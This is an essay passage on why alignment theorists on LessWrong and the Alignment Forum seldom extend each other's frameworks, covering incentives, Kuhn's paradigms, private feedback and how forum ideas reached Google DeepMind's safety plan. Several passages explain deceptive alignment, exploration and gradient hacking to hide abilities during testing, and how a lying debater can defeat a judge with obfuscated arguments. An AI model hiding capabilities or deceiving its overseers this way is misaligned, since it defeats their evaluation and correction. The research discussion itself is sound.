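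He rejected the critics' larger conclusion. People had told him that many of his own most successful projects would fail, and he thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but executed the project badly. He had a stake in that judgment as an adviser, but that stake also makes his admission about the lost weeks more credible. Referees can do little about this kind of waste, because the weeks are gone by the time there is a paper to review. A required literature review helps mainly by getting researchers to read earlier, since they expect to be asked about prior work. Redwood lost the weeks even though it had an academic adviser and was publishing at a refereed conference.

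Reading the literature before posting also has drawbacks. In a LessWrong discussion about how to catalogue alignment ideas, one commenter described years of researching subjects thoroughly before saying anything about them. The commenter often got exhausted and lost interest before writing, so nobody found out whether the original idea was any good. The reading could also replace whatever was unusual in the commenter's own view without the commenter noticing. Writing the view down before reading would have avoided this, but the commenter rarely did so. Because none of this thinking was public, other people could neither correct the commenter's misconceptions nor find a collaborator.

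Another participant saw the trade-off but doubted that authors gain much by showing they have thought about something without looking into what others thought. A stronger objection is that an author who doesn't read saves a week, but every reader then has to work out whether ivy preferences are trellis goals under another name. The commenter complains only about the burden on the writer. Because duplication makes work for everyone else, it is reasonable to expect authors to do some reading even when it hurts their enthusiasm.

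The two agreed that an ordinary search often fails to find an idea's predecessors, because people use completely different words for essentially the same idea. The commenter wanted a system that links posts which repeat, support or contradict each other, and that gives karma to the people who find the links. This would directly reward a kind of filling. The other participant pointed out that language models already give decent answers when people ask which LessWrong posts cover an idea. If difficulty searching were the main obstacle, authors should now be overlooking fewer predecessors. However, chatbots also bring in more authors. *Raemon's Shortform* describes a twenty-minute test in which Raemon asked several chatbots where to post, and every one included LessWrong among its suggestions.

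### Grants, prizes and jobs

Funding could matter more than karma to people who live on it. Newcomers to alignment often start with a fellowship or a short grant, and a researcher with only a few months has good reason not to spend the first two learning somebody else's mathematics. Repairing the definition of trellis goals will impress only a funder who already knows what trellis goals are, while a researcher with a named agenda is easier to describe and remember. This is a plausible argument about what grants encourage, but it doesn't show what grantmakers choose.

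John Wentworth, who developed the natural abstractions framework, drew a different conclusion from the same short grants in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each have a few months. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, makes no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth argued that this pattern, repeated across the field, leaves most researchers working on whatever is easy, whether or not it matters.

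Both of them started from other people's ideas, and the next researcher might well be able to use Bob's results. Wentworth complains that funding rewards easy progress, while the usual complaint about the forums is that authors make no progress on each other's ideas at all. Short grants could cause the first problem among experimenters and the second among theorists, but then something other than the grants has to explain why the two groups differ.

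Wentworth offered the model as speculation and mostly assumed that the field had gone wrong. One reviewer wrote that Wentworth was mistaken about the technical background of people in MATS, a large training programme, and guessed that the essay got its 328 karma because it was provocative. Another reviewer found much of the essay insightful.

Steinhardt was disappointed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had passed over academics he considered obvious choices for funding. He attributed this to a bias against academia, though he noted that Open Philanthropy disagreed. If he is right, funding has favoured people outside the institutions that train researchers to survey earlier work.

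Prize contests are one of the few rewards on the forum for working on someone else's idea, because the sponsor sets the question and entrants have to learn the sponsor's framework. Dai had not been following Stuart Armstrong's work on counterfactual oracles, which are question-answering systems that trainers score only on occasions when nobody reads the answer. When Armstrong announced a contest, Dai wanted to enter, so he read the latest posts to find out where the research stood. However, one of the researchers who answered Dai's earlier post feared that prizes would make people less willing to cooperate and share ideas.

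Donors could also pay directly for work on other people's ideas. Dai suggested in 2019 that organisations should support researchers who spend most of their time commenting on other people's posts, and knew of none that did. An EA Forum list of projects for donors proposed a "formalization office" to check and formalise other researchers' results, with the complaint that it shouldn't take months for someone else to formalise a result of Wentworth's. In a discussion of whether funders should award grants based on online debate, one participant objected that such debate probably works as well as it does because no money depends on it.

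In 2026 two funders supported the Alignment Journal, a new refereed journal for mostly theoretical work. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, funded its first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave further support. The journal does not strictly require novelty. It accepts work that synthesises earlier research, and it asks for counterexamples, refutations of published results, and failed attempts at formalisation, provided the author can explain the failure. It rejects essays that set out an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The journal's team also proposed paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, since expert time spent on informal review generally goes unrewarded.

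This reverses most of the rewards that critics blame. But backing one journal does not commit either fund to judging individual applicants differently.

Employers may be pushing in the same direction for other reasons. Resolution is a nonprofit that uses heavy automation to work on a range of alignment problems. Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he now expects less of it as a place for open-ended thinking, and that it may mainly want people to work on research directions others have already mapped out. He meant this as a criticism, but someone who thinks too many people in the field are proposing new framings might welcome it.

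### Which incentive is peculiar to the forums

Easy publication and credit for novelty can't explain a problem that is special to the forums, because both exist elsewhere. Universities reward novelty too, and posting a preprint takes little effort once the paper is written. One commenter blamed the forums' lack of standards for a rush to set new research directions and invent "cool terminology". The same commenter cited an older paper about troubling trends in machine-learning scholarship and expected the forums to reproduce many of the same failures. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Leo Gao observed that bad incentives leave many fields with mostly poor work and a few people who do good work anyway. The journal's founders noted in *An alignment journal coming soon* that reviewers elsewhere also have weak incentives.

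The forums differ more from other fields in how little they reward work other than new frameworks. A mathematician who sharpens someone else's theorem can publish the result, and it will count when she applies for a job, while a forum author who sharpens someone else's definition may get forty karma on a comment. If this is the important difference, limiting new frameworks would not help much, but rewarding repairs and refutations would.

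If incentives were the main cause, theorists should build on one another more when they write for journals than when they write for the forums. Holtman's example of a neglected approach to corrigibility counts against this, because its inventors published it in academic papers. Among posts by the same author, those that extend someone else's framework should also get less karma than those that introduce a new one. Karma is public, so someone could check this on a few hundred posts. Experimental posts compete for the same votes, so if experimenters on the forums readily use each other's results, karma can't be the main reason that theorists don't.

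If incentives are the explanation, people who ignore karma should also behave differently. The author who compared the five posts called karma "meaningless internet points" and kept doing month-long projects that earned little of it. In this one case, though, the projects served the author's own long-term research agenda rather than building on somebody else's framework.

The Alignment Journal will be a better test because it changes the rewards but not the subject. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. If theorists who have only published their own frameworks start submitting papers that repair or refute each other's, incentives were probably holding them back. If they just rewrite their existing frameworks as journal papers, the cause is something else.

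## The explanation from the subject: a field without shared foundations needs many framings

Some researchers think that theorists on the forums would neglect one another's frameworks even if readers rewarded repairs, because nobody yet knows which frameworks are worth repairing. They draw on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which used "paradigm" for an achievement so successful that a group of scientists takes it as the model for further work. Scientists who share a paradigm agree on which problems matter and what would count as solving them, while those without one split into schools. Until the end of the seventeenth century, people who studied light held rival versions of Epicurean, Aristotelian and Platonic theories. Kuhn wrote that each author "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations" and often argued with other schools as much as with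 nature.

### Why extending a framework may be a bad bet

Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, quoted this description and wrote that it very much applied to alignment. He argued that alignment was mostly a problem that hadn't happened yet, on technology nobody had invented. Researchers lacked both the answers and the right way to think about the problem, so finding new frames was a central part of the job. He wanted newcomers who weren't committed to senior researchers' strategies, because he was fairly sure the existing frames weren't enough.

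So the pattern critics complain about is partly what a well-known theorist advised people to do. But he also told them to read a good deal of earlier work, partly to find out which strategies had already failed. He suggested drawing on fields other alignment researchers don't know, such as systems biology or economics. He quoted Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment research produces knowledge, as saying that most people who set out in a direction "no one else has tried" pick the most obvious one.

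Some invented numbers make the argument clearer. Suppose each current framing has a 5% chance of being basically right. A careful repair of trellis goals is then worth about a twentieth of what it would be worth if we knew the framing was sound. If twenty researchers all work on trellis goals, there is a 5% chance that they are working on something sound. If they try $n$ separate framings, each with an independent chance $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

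$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which comes to 64% when $p$ is 0.05 and $n$ is 20.

The 64% figure holds only if the framings fail independently, but twenty people who learned about alignment from the same posts may all make the same mistake. It also requires that one person be enough to make a framing useful. If that takes five people, the twenty researchers can try only four framings, and the chance falls to 19%. Even a 64% chance isn't worth much if nobody can work out which framing is right. So even if the argument for many framings gives researchers a good reason not to extend existing ones, it still depends on people testing them.

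### Wentworth's disappointment

Wentworth had hoped that alignment would develop a paradigm and then progress much faster. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he called that hope "basically dead". He thought researchers had begun to form a paradigm, but around the wrong work. He compared them to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

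He argued that the field selects for researchers who choose easy problems, and he also described what he thought happens in a researcher's head. In his example, Carol is studying how to get an AI system to report what it knows. She realises that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, in which case nobody would see the failure or learn from it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, for example by telling herself that the easier problem will help with near-term systems, which will then solve the hard one.

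He also imagined the head of an AI company choosing between two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is too hard to be compatible with a race to build powerful AI. The other's views, read loosely, allow the race, so the company adopts a version of them. If this happens, agreement on an approach may only show that the approach was convenient.

He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc and helping them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. His impression, from meeting such people at one alignment theory conference, ILIAD, was that they could see ways into the hard problems.

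Commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* disputed whether anyone can tell so early that work is a dead end. One compared alignment to language models, noting that many specialists long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matchers and that few people at first noticed the paper on how performance improves with scale. When GPT-2 appeared, the commenter wrote, it was unclear whether its made-up stories were a step towards general intelligence or an amusement, and interpretability might be in the same position now. A reply defending Wentworth's claims agreed that interpretability could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times longer than it seemed to have, so the disagreement was as much about the time available as about foundations.

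Another commenter, whom MIRI had once supported, said that MIRI had promoted agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, which led many people to conclude that any similar approach was doomed. The commenter also thought MIRI had engaged too little with earlier research, out of hubris. If that is right, some of the neglect came from MIRI's choices and could have been avoided even without a paradigm.

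Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but unhappy to see the conference drawn into an "alignment culture war". He thought blanket dismissals of mainstream work were silly. He was excited about sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts people can try to interpret, and thought research on debate was vitally important. He thought theory was neglected and might prove crucial, but might also come too late. If it succeeded, he thought, it would be by engaging with ordinary experimental work. He quoted a colleague, Adam Shai, who said that people who disagree with the mainstream should show that their ideas work, or do the mainstream's job better.

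One reply accepted that mainstream work is valuable but argued that an additional researcher would accomplish more in theory, because so few people work on it. That seems a good reason to fund theorists, but it doesn't justify their working apart from everyone else or answer Gietelink Oldenziel's point about engagement.

### Replacing the dominant concepts

Ngo's *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) gives a reason to work outside the mainstream that depends less on the talent of the people involved. An ontology is the set of concepts people use to divide up a subject. Machine-learning researchers used to assume that one gives an AI system a goal by specifying a reward function, so telling a system what to do in English hardly made sense to them. Alignment researchers, meanwhile, were already discussing situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of what it is and its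 circumstances. Ngo argues that the alignment researchers' concepts won out because they described language models better.

Ngo thinks alignment researchers wasted effort translating these concepts for machine-learning researchers, and sometimes confused themselves. His example is the term "goal misgeneralization", used when a system learns a goal that fits its training but pursues the wrong thing elsewhere. He objects that the term implies there is a well-defined correct way to generalise. For the invented warehouse robot, for example, stacking boxes everywhere and stacking them only near a yellow line both fit everything it saw in training. He also now puts much less value on a paper he wrote to explain alignment in the language of deep learning.

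Ngo thinks that much of the alignment community is now stuck with poor concepts of its own, including "scheming" and the division of risks into misuse and misalignment. He concludes that progress comes from developing a different ontology until it can replace the old one, and that its developers should meanwhile protect it from premature criticism in the old terms. He concedes that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better grounded in existing literature.

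His history supports developing unusual concepts more than it supports protecting them. People accepted the concept of situational awareness largely because language models appeared and the older concepts described them badly. Protecting concepts also makes it hard to tell a promising ontology from a bad one. One commenter who was trying to build a new ontology admitted they couldn't tell whether the attempt was succeeding, and didn't expect other people to know either.

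The readers who replied to Ngo disagreed about one of his favourite examples, understanding language models through the characters, or personas, they take on. One saw only "unfalsifiable just so stories". Another thought the idea had probably helped guide experiments by Owain Evans, who studies how training a model on one thing changes its behaviour elsewhere, but wasn't sure how much. If it did, that would count as uptake, and it would show that an unusual ontology can influence experiments long before it replaces an existing one.

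### What a paradigm has to do

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks people on LessWrong have misunderstood Kuhn. Wentworth had told researchers to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, as a necessary step towards a paradigm. Kwa replied that researchers don't arrive at a paradigm by talking until they settle on an average of their frames. In Kuhn's account, a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that researchers already consider acute. It takes an impressive result to persuade people that some part of the frame behind it is right.

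Kwa therefore recommended asking other researchers which problems they consider important, and then using one's own frame to work on those problems. He suggested looking for problems that five very different people, including Nate Soares of MIRI, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, would all recognise. He later added that people first have to develop their frames enough to solve anything with them.

Kwa has the better reading of Kuhn, and Ngo's history of situational awareness fits it. But Kwa's advice is hard to follow in alignment because, as Shah observed, people often accept a result and still deny that it matters. One essayist on the EA Forum described a range of opinion about experiments on today's systems, from the view that a method that aligns weaker systems will also align AI that matches human abilities to the view that success with weaker systems is no evidence of that. A result that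 impresses people at the first extreme won't persuade people at the second. If the five researchers in Kwa's list fall at different points on this range, they may agree on very few problems.

Another critic doubts that Kuhn is much use here. The critic knows of no later study that defines terms like "normal science" precisely enough to check them against data. Kuhn also wrote mostly about fields such as physics, where people without a shared paradigm can disagree about what counts as an explanation, whereas AI safety researchers broadly agree on the goal but are confused about how to reach it. The critic prefers studies of complicated engineering projects such as the Apollo programme for that situation. The critic also expects theories of AI agents to resemble biology more than physics, so most of the work would come after researchers understood the basics and could communicate. On this view,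 confusion about foundations is a poor reason for researchers not to use each other's results.

### Splitting the paradigm into parts

Shimi tried to find a way for researchers to share some of their foundations without sharing all of them. He had noticed that when he read a new post on the Alignment Forum, the author's name was often his best clue to how it fit into the field. In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, a trained reader can tell where a paper fits without knowing who wrote it, because most results belong to a few familiar types.

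He reduced alignment to the phrase "make AIs well-behaved" and split the research into three kinds of work:

- saying what "AIs" or "well-behaved" means
- exploring what follows from a definition
- solving the problem, given a definition of each

He opposed adopting one paradigm for everything. A paradigm about something fundamental, such as agency, might take decades or centuries to produce a solution, and a single fixed definition of the problem might be the wrong one. He thought several paradigms could coexist as long as authors made clear which definitions they were using.

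Under Shimi's scheme, "Trellis Goals" could define "AIs" as robots trained by reward and "well-behaved" as keeping the same goal when the surroundings change. If "Ivy Preferences" used the same definition of good behaviour for language models, a reader could see at once that the condition added after the power strip discovery may apply to both. This weakens the argument from bad bets, because someone who doubts half of a framework can still build on the other half.

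Shimi acknowledged that the scheme doesn't fit some work, including Wentworth's on abstraction, and planned to test it by using it to review forum posts. One reader liked the scheme but asked what anybody should do differently, and thought people were already fairly good at not committing to one paradigm too early. The objection is reasonable, because the scheme only helps if authors use it, and an author whose terms are vague gains nothing personally by revealing that.

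The EA Forum essayist similarly proposed that people who write research agendas should state their assumptions and how success would help, and that others should then attack the assumptions. The essayist called this "steering", as opposed to "rowing", which means working within an agenda. Shimi (2022) gave a reason for doing this in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, arguing that unchecked assumptions do more damage to science and engineering than anything else. He pointed out that even a randomised survey assumes that what it measures doesn't depend on the fine detail of people's social networks.

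The main drawback of examining assumptions is the time it takes. One commenter on the essay thought that only established researchers could do it well, and that they would do more good with direct research. The essayist also worried that a few influential people might wrongly rule out a promising approach. These seem good reasons to keep the exercise small, but authors can write down their own assumptions quickly.

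### Why frameworks also go unrefuted

The argument from missing foundations is a better explanation of why people don't extend frameworks than of why they don't refute them. If most framings are probably mistaken, showing that one is mistaken should be among the most useful things a researcher can do, and should often take much less work than developing it.

A defender could answer that refuting an idea also requires shared standards. In the thread under Gietelink Oldenziel's remarks, a commenter claimed to know of several specific problems that defeat most attempts at alignment. By their account, they had explained these problems to tens or hundreds of newcomers, who kept running into them. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that researchers in the criticised areas understood such worries very well. The commenter didn't believe him, and the two had no agreed way to settle the question.

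But researchers have refuted ideas in alignment without a shared paradigm. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied whether a system could work out what people want by watching what they do. They proved that behaviour isn't enough, even if the system prefers simpler explanations, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes. Both Shimi and the EA Forum essayist used Armstrong's work on this question as an example. The refutation was possible because the approach relied on an assumption clear enough to be proved wrong. Many frameworks may go unrefuted because they are still too vague for that, and their authors can make them more precise without waiting for the field to mature.

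### How long the excuse lasts

Kuhn's history sets no limit on how long a field can go without a shared paradigm. People studied light for some two thousand years before they had one, so almost any length of failure is compatible with being pre-paradigmatic. One commenter on Wentworth's essay defended long periods with nothing to show, pointing out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. But researchers can still get criticism from other people during such years. Another commenter replied that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, though the commenter didn't know how many were technical.

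Kuhn called his own division between the periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic", because something much like a paradigm already guides each of the early schools. So while a field lacks shared foundations, theorists can be excused for ignoring other schools, but not for ignoring others in their own. Two theorists who both accept trellis goals should be able to use the same definition and correct each other's proofs. Those who abandon the framework can also write down why, so that newcomers can follow Wentworth's advice to learn which strategies have failed.

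One of Wentworth's reasons has also weakened since 2021, when he wrote that alignment concerned technology nobody had invented. Researchers now have AI agents they can study. Theorists who write only about systems far more capable than today's can still use that excuse, but they also have more reason to state their assumptions precisely, because other people can check little else for now.

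## The reply that ideas accumulate through people and laboratory agendas

Another defence is that few forum posts extend earlier ones, but that this shows little about whether ideas accumulate. Researchers also pass ideas on by talking, commenting on drafts, mentoring, changing jobs and writing internal plans, which rarely leave links on a forum.

In the trellis goals example, suppose the author had sent a draft to a friend at an AI company who noticed the power strip, so the published definition was already sound. A year later the company hires her, and her new team starts moving the yellow line around in every training run because she has explained why it matters. Nobody writes a follow-up post, so someone counting posts would conclude that the framework had been abandoned, although people had corrected it, used it and taught it to colleagues. The people best placed to extend a framework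 may even write the least about it, since they can explain it to their colleagues in person.

People mostly make this case in conversation and in comments. One of the clearer statements comes from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Farquhar, who doubts it. In the LessWrong discussion about reviewing alignment posts, he wrote that he had heard people say there was no problem to fix, because alignment researchers were "great at sending out their work for feedback from actual peers" and the Alignment Forum supplied useful feedback too. Another participant pointed out that some posts get a detailed review in a private Google document before they appear.

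### Feedback that only the author sees

Rohin Shah's habit of sending comments straight to authors is a good example of this defence. He estimated that publishing them might take ten times the work, partly because he would hold himself to a higher standard in public, as he thought he should. He had also written several technical reviews as public comments in the previous six months or so. He guessed that they were worth little to anyone except the authors, because he had written them for particular people whose views he knew.

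If Shah is right, publishing his private comments would take a lot of effort and help few readers. But an author who learns from him that an idea fails will probably drop it, and the next person to think of it has no way to find out why it fails. This is the missing ratchet that Gavin complained about. Shah was also guessing how much the comments would help readers he mostly doesn't hear from.

Farquhar thought it unlikely that private feedback was enough. He expected researchers to ask for too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable and takes work to use. He also expected them to give too little, since careful comments take effort. He worried that the community would form cliques whose members felt good about their own work and didn't engage with other people's concerns. He offered no measurements, but Shah's picture of the field makes the worry plausible.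 Shah said you had little hope of finding uncontroversial work unless you looked inside a particular cluster, such as the people working on debate or on shard theory. If researchers mostly send drafts to people in their own cluster, their reviewers will share many of their assumptions.

Shah did think that people working on "prosaic alignment", meaning the alignment of systems built roughly the way today's are, were already doing a little more reviewing each year. So the defence may hold for these researchers but not for the theorists the critics have in mind.

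### Where the writers went

A researcher's career is easier to trace than their conversations. Paul Christiano published most of his early alignment writing on his own blog, and the Alignment Forum republished a series of these posts when it opened in 2018. In a 2014 post he proposed that an AI system should take the actions its overseer would approve of, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. He then joined OpenAI, and in 2017 he was first author of a paper, with colleagues there and at DeepMind, on training AI systems from people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour. Companies later used this method to train chatbots. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which published the problem of eliciting latent knowledge that year.

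He kept returning to the question of how people can judge a system that knows more than they do, and two large companies took it up in their research programmes. It is harder to say what the posts contributed, because he might have done the same experiments without writing a blog, and his colleagues had ideas of their own.

Evan Hubinger was the first author of a 2019 paper on learned optimization, which he and his co-authors also published as a series of forum posts. He later joined Anthropic, where he came to lead a team that looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail. Before joining DeepMind, Shah wrote a series on learning human values for the Alignment Forum and summarised the field's research in his newsletter. His career is the most persuasive example for this reply, because he was one of the people who had read the most forum research and he became the first author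 of a company's safety plan.

### What Google DeepMind took from the forums

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to keep very capable AI from severely harming humanity. Its thirty authors include Farquhar and Alex Turner, who has criticized the field's vocabulary. Because AI systems might work against their developers, the paper proposes training them to pursue the right goals, and restricting and monitoring them in case that fails.

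Judging by its citations, this plan draws little on the forums. Of its several hundred references, eight are labelled "Alignment Forum". Two of those report experiments on language models, one is a survey of the field by Shah, and the other five are conceptual. Some forum posts lack the label, such as one by Beth Barnes on debate, which is listed with only a title and a year. The list also includes seven informal pieces that Christiano wrote alone between 2014 and 2022.

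The argument depends on these sources more than a reader would guess from the numbers. It begins with informed oversight, the principle that developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. Shah and colleagues define this principle without citing anyone, although Christiano had written about the "informed oversight problem" on his blog in 2016 and a MIRI paper used the term the same year.

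The method they most want to develop is debate between two copies of the same system, with a person as the judge. It works only if exposing a lie is easier than getting away with one. For example, if one copy drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long, a lawyer would need a very long time to check it all, but could quickly check a few bad lines that the second copy picked out.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in a 2018 paper, and later researchers found ways for a liar to win. The judge follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, so a dishonest debater can call a statement true in one line and false in another. Barnes and Christiano suggested a form of cross-examination to prevent this. A debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether the statement is true. The opponent then doesn't know which answer would help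 it, and the rules penalise it if its answer contradicts what it said before. In an idealised mathematical version of debate, this change lets a judge with limited computing power settle a larger class of problems.

In her 2020 post, Barnes described a harder problem that researchers call obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with an argument of $n$ steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only guess, and finds the bad step with probability $1/n$. With a thousand steps, the step they pick is 99.9% likely to be sound, so the judge will usually see nothing wrong.

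In 2023 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras addressed a different weakness, the original proposal's assumption that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. They designed a version in which the honest debater can argue for the truth efficiently even if only the liar has unlimited power. Brown-Cohen is a core contributor to the DeepMind plan, which lists obfuscated arguments among the problems that theorists still need to work on. This counts as uptake, because without Barnes's post the plan would be missing one of the main known reasons why its preferred method might fail.

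The DeepMind researchers chose to concentrate on debate partly for its "compelling theoretical properties", so in this case a company's priorities rest partly on conceptual work. Experiments alone would not have made debate an obvious choice. According to the review by Shah and colleagues, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on a reading test in two early studies with human debaters. A later study found that debate helped when strong human debaters took part but not when GPT-4 replaced them. Another team trained models to debate themselves, which raised accuracy by about 4%.

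The author lists support the idea that people carry this work forward. Christiano helped write both the original proposal and the cross-examination fix, Irving worked on the 2018 and 2023 papers, and Brown-Cohen worked on the 2023 paper and the plan. But every step is also public, so a newcomer could follow the work without knowing anyone involved. Because the steps alternate between forum posts and papers, counting only the posts would miss many of them.

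The plan also uses two of Hubinger's posts. A dangerous system might hide its abilities during testing, and developers could try to bring them out with further training. If they use reinforcement learning, the system can avoid revealing an ability by never trying the actions that would earn a reward, which Hubinger called exploration hacking. If they train it on examples of good performance, it would have to resist or manipulate the changes to its own network. Hubinger called this gradient hacking, and it is much harder for the system to do. Shah and colleagues use this distinction to recommend that developers try several methods and compare the results.

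### Ideas that arrive without their sources

The DeepMind authors say they worry most about deceptive alignment, by which they mean a system that pursues a long-term goal its developers don't want, knows that they don't want it, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. The term comes from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and his colleagues, which isn't in the plan's references. For the definition, the DeepMind authors cite later accounts by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Yet Vladimir Mikulik, one of the 2019 paper's five authors, is a core contributor to the plan.

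This helps the defence, because someone tracing citations to the 2019 paper would not find one of the most important documents to use its ideas. It also shows that a missing citation isn't always a loss, because a newcomer can start from this document without reading the original. Shah and colleagues define the term and explain how such a system might arise. They argue that flawed training signals are common and that planning ability is very likely to improve. They are least sure of the remaining step, in which a system learns an unwanted long-term goal. They rate it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and wrote in 2025 that they had not yet observed it. But a newcomer who starts here can't see that the definition has changed. The 2019 paper was about a system that behaves well during training to avoid being modified, and its definition didn't include disempowering people.

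The plan also shows that public explanation matters even when many of its authors know the field first-hand. The DeepMind authors base their account of misalignment partly on published work, citing the deep-learning paper that Ngo now values much less. That paper gave them a source that machine-learning researchers would recognise.

### What the plan leaves out

The defence is much weaker for the theory that critics complain about most. Shah and colleagues leave agent foundations out of their approach because they don't think it is mature enough to be confident it will help. They consider it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030, so they favour methods they could quickly add to companies' existing training methods. They still call agent foundations worth investing in as a longer-term bet.

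Kirchner and colleagues listed the five most prolific authors in their "alignment foundations" group, and the DeepMind reference list names only two of them. Stuart Armstrong appears for papers on AI races and AI forecasting, and as a co-author of MIRI's paper on corrigibility. John Wentworth appears for one objection to oversight, that overseers can't learn about a danger from a system that never thought about it. For example, a system might design a new material with catastrophic properties it hadn't considered, and asking it about side effects would reveal nothing. DeepMind accepts this but classifies such cases as mistakes, which it leaves out of scope because it thinks they are much less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm. So Wentworth's objection helped mark the limits of the plan, but the plan doesn't answer it. His main framework, natural abstractions, doesn't appear.

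Theorists' ideas may reach companies in ways that a reference list doesn't show. Turner helped develop shard theory and is a core contributor to the plan, yet its reference list contains none of the posts that set the theory out. He may have changed his mind, or his colleagues may have thought the theory wasn't ready. Either way, hiring him did not put shard theory into the company's published plan.

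### What would count against the defence

A defender could reply that shard theory influenced the plan without anyone mentioning it. That is possible, but if we treat a citation as evidence that people used an idea, and a missing citation as evidence that they absorbed it too thoroughly to need one, no document could ever count against the claim.

One fairer test is whether work on an idea continues after the people who developed it leave. If the idea exists mainly in one person's head, the work should fade. Debate has passed this test so far. Neither Irving nor Christiano is an author of the DeepMind plan, but the researchers there still intend to work on debate. Other frameworks may not do as well, and comparing what teams published before and after a founder left could test this.

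Someone with access to a laboratory could also test the claim about conversation directly by asking ten researchers, separately, for the best known objection to a framework their group uses and for the group's answer to it. If most describe the same objection and answer, the group has accumulated something that outsiders can't see. If they describe ten different objections, or nobody can remember why the group stopped using an earlier version, conversation has not preserved much.

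Even a group that passed would have helped only its own members. A defender might reply, with some reason, that the people who build powerful AI need the knowledge more than forum readers do. But several companies are building it. Shah and colleagues themselves write that safeguards against misuse at one developer achieve little if others don't adopt them, because an attacker can switch to the less secure system. Knowledge that stays inside one company is limited in a similar way.

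It also leaves out people who don't yet belong to an institution. In the discussion that Farquhar took part in, an independent researcher wished for academic collaborators, or for somebody to teach him how to get work accepted by machine-learning venues, and said the gap felt too large to cross alone. He was told that learning to write such papers is one of the main things doctoral students do in their first year or two. That fairly describes how a skill passes from person to person, but it is little help to someone without a supervisor.

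## Frameworks that led to experiments: learned optimization, latent knowledge, shard theory and simulators

Four frameworks from the forums led, more or less directly, to experiments on trained systems. The experiments are public, so anyone can check whether people extended, tested and corrected a framework and agreed on what its terms mean, without guessing what researchers said in private.

### Goals that training did not intend

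In 2019 Evan Hubinger and his co-authors argued that training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this learned goal might differ from the one its developers intended. It is hard to tell whether a real network searches in this sense, so experimenters dropped that condition. Lauro Langosco, David Krueger and colleagues, who cited the 2019 paper, called the remaining problem goal misgeneralization and demonstrated it in simple game-playing agents. They trained one agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still headed for the corner. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) listed misgeneralized goals as a concern of both Krueger's laboratory and DeepMind. So other people extended the 2019 idea, tested part of it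 and corrected it. Arb Research's 2025 survey of technical safety work, a successor to Gavin's list of agendas, still treats goal misgeneralization as one of the field's standard problems. Other researchers have since observed deceptive behaviour in language models, sometimes after deliberately training it in and sometimes without.

### Shard theory and the cheese

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who set out shard theory in 2022, had an explanation for agents like the one in the maze. In their account, reward strengthens whatever was going on in the system just before it arrived. A toddler who grabs a cup of juice and enjoys it becomes more likely to grab juice the next time she sees it. After many such episodes she has a collection of motivations, or shards, each active in its own situations, and none of them has to be a desire for reward. Turner and Pope expected something similar in AI systems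 trained by reinforcement.

Few people took up the whole theory. Thomas and Eli counted about four to six people on "Team Shard", which had started that spring. But they used one of Turner's arguments against a plan by Stuart Armstrong's group to list the possible extrapolations of a system's reward data and choose a safe one. Thomas objected that even a correct extrapolation wouldn't tell anyone how to train a network to care about it, because reward is not what a trained network aims at. That objection depends on Turner's claim, so it counts as uptake.

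To study a real network, Turner's team took one of Langosco's maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. They wrote down predictions before seeing results and invited forum readers to do the same, which made it harder to claim afterwards that the theory had predicted everything. When the cheese was outside its usual region, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how far away the cheese was. The team found eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing them they could partly control where the agent went.

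They also tried a cruder method. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, in each case. Then they subtracted one set from the other. When they took this difference away from the activations during a run, the agent behaved much as if it couldn't see the cheese. Within months they had tried the same arithmetic on GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. If $a(\cdot)$ stands for the activations a text produces at some layer, they replaced the model's activations $a$ with

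$$a' = a + c\,[\,a(\text{Love}) - a(\text{Hate})\,],$$

where $c$ sets the strength. Given an opening about hating someone, the edited model continued it affectionately.

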